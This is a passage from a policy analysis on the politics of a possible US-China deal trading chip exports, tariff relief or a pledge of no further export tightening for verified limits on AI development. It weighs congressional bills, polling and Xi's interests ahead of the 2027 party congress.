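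The White House wants to keep selling older chips. Bessent said in November, days after BIS filed its toughest rule, that no further restrictions on these were needed, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The activist Laura Loomer, a Trump supporter, has attacked the OVERWATCH Act as "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight", as quoted in Freifeld's *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China*. Brian Mast, the Republican who sponsored the bill in the House, rejected the criticism. Her attack suggests that part of Trump's base would defend almost any arrangement he made with Xi as the tough option. A Democratic president couldn't count on that defense for the same terms.

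### What voters might accept

Americans seem more supportive of AI limits than of chip sales. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and security think tank, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development.

American attitudes to China have softened a little. The Pew Research Center found in spring 2025 that 77 per cent of Americans had an unfavourable view of China, down from 81 per cent a year earlier, and that a third called it an enemy, down from 42 per cent. Later that year, 53 per cent told the Chicago Council on Global Affairs that the United States should pursue friendly cooperation and engagement with China. The public has been more hostile to selling China technology. In the Chicago Council's 2021 survey, a large majority favoured barring American companies from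 selling it sensitive high-tech products.

The survey questions were general, and all the surveys came before the Nvidia affair, which has probably hardened opinion on chips. None included a question about the trade itself, and most voters would follow politicians they trust on such an unfamiliar idea. But a president would find it easier to defend limits combined with talks than limits in exchange for chip access.

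### What Xi has to show by 2027

Xi could count on ratification, because the standing committee of China's legislature, which ratifies treaties, doesn't reject what the party leadership has approved. His domestic audience is the senior party, army and government officials who will gather for the party congress in the autumn of 2027. The congress chooses the leadership every five years, and Xi, in power since 2012, could take a fourth term. By then he will want calm relations with Washington, American treatment of China as an equal, and visible progress on Chinese technology.

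An AI agreement could help Xi show that China is the equal of the United States, as the SALT agreements did for Brezhnev with the Soviet Union. He could appear at a party congress as one of two leaders setting the rules for the most important technology of the age. Taking chips as part of the bargain would weaken that message. In 2018 Xi told Chinese scientists that a country can't get core technologies by asking, buying or begging for them, and the party's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips. If he then accepted foreign limits on Chinese laboratories in return for Nvidia processors, he would be holding back Chinese development to get a technology he had said China couldn't buy. China would also depend on Washington, which could stop the deliveries as it stopped the H20 in 2025.

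Some Chinese companies also benefit from continued controls. Huawei designs the chips that replace Nvidia's, SMIC manufactures them, and CXMT, a memory maker, is trying to produce the high-bandwidth memory that China can't easily import. All three have customers who would rather buy American, but the controls and Beijing's purchasing orders push those customers to buy from them. The controls hurt companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, which want the computing power that American chips would provide. Private internet companies have had little success in resisting the party since its crackdown on them in 2020 and 2021.

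The Chinese chipmakers Huawei and SMIC gain when Washington keeps Nvidia out of China, but they lose when Washington or its allies stop selling and servicing chipmaking tools. Beijing attacked the three American bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Relief on tools would help China make its own chips, so Xi could present it as serving self-reliance. For Washington, this is a worse concession than finished chips, because a factory with the tools keeps producing chips.

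The army and the Ministry of State Security would oppose the limits, because they would have to let foreigners check Chinese data centres, or at least accept a device that reported on them, in the year of the army's centenary. Xi can overrule them, and his control of the media would let him present any American concession as the correction of an unjust policy, without mentioning what China gave in return. But an American president would have to tell Congress that China had given up something valuable, and Chinese officials would see that in the American press.

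### Three packages compared

| Package | What the president could deliver alone | Who could block it in Washington | Who could block it in Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for limits | H200-class chips, after 30 days' notice if the defence bill passes | Congress; the departments that share licensing decisions with Commerce | Xi, on grounds of self-reliance; officials who control purchases |
| Tariff relief for limits | Cuts to many existing duties | Protected industries and unions, through Congress | Laboratories and security agencies, by opposing the limits |
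| No further tightening in return for limits | A promise about BIS's own rules | Congress, by tightening them itself | The same, and officials who doubt that the promise would last |

The American half of the limit needs Congress under every package, and American AI companies that oppose pacing could try to stop it there.

**Chips for limits** is the hardest bargain to win support for in either capital. Congress is about to bar the chips that China would most want, and Beijing has been turning away many of those that remain legal. If Trump signs the defence bill this month, the Blackwell ban will run until about June 2028, past China's party congress and into an American presidential campaign. He would then have about seven months to license such chips before his term ends in January 2029, unless Congress extends the ban. Congress could allow a deal by adding a waiver that applies if China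 accepts verified limits, as it did for emigration in the Jackson-Vanik amendment, but few members who have just spent a year fighting to restrict chip sales will want to write one.

**Tariff relief for limits** would be the easiest bargain to carry at home. The US trade representative can cut duties under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the basis of most of Trump's first-term tariffs on China, without a vote in Congress. Importers and shoppers would gain, and security hawks would have less to object to. For Beijing, a tariff cut implies no dependence on American technology, and exporters across China would benefit. American steelworkers and manufacturers would complain, and their senators would have a say on the American half of the limit. But tariff cuts are still worth little next to chips, and Washington has had less to offer since the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs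 in February.

**A pledge not to tighten further** suits Xi best. He would not have to buy anything, Huawei would keep its home market, and if the pledge covered chipmaking tools, it would please the companies that have the least use for H200s. He could present it as the end of American escalation. The Busan truce, in which Washington suspended the affiliates rule, shows that both governments can tolerate such an arrangement for at least a year.

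It is also the easiest promise for others to break. If Trump made it today, Congress would break it within weeks by passing the defence bill. Bessent has also weakened it by saying, with nothing in return, that older chips need no further restrictions. The pledge would be worth more after the bill becomes law, when Congress has most of what it has asked for and Beijing can see what the next round of restrictions might look like. A president could then add a promise to veto any extension of the Blackwell ban. The ban would expire unless two-thirds of both houses voted to override him, so for once the legal default would favour the deal. The promise would still end with his presidency, so Beijing would have to decide whether two years of American restraint on chips was worth a limit that might set its laboratories back permanently.
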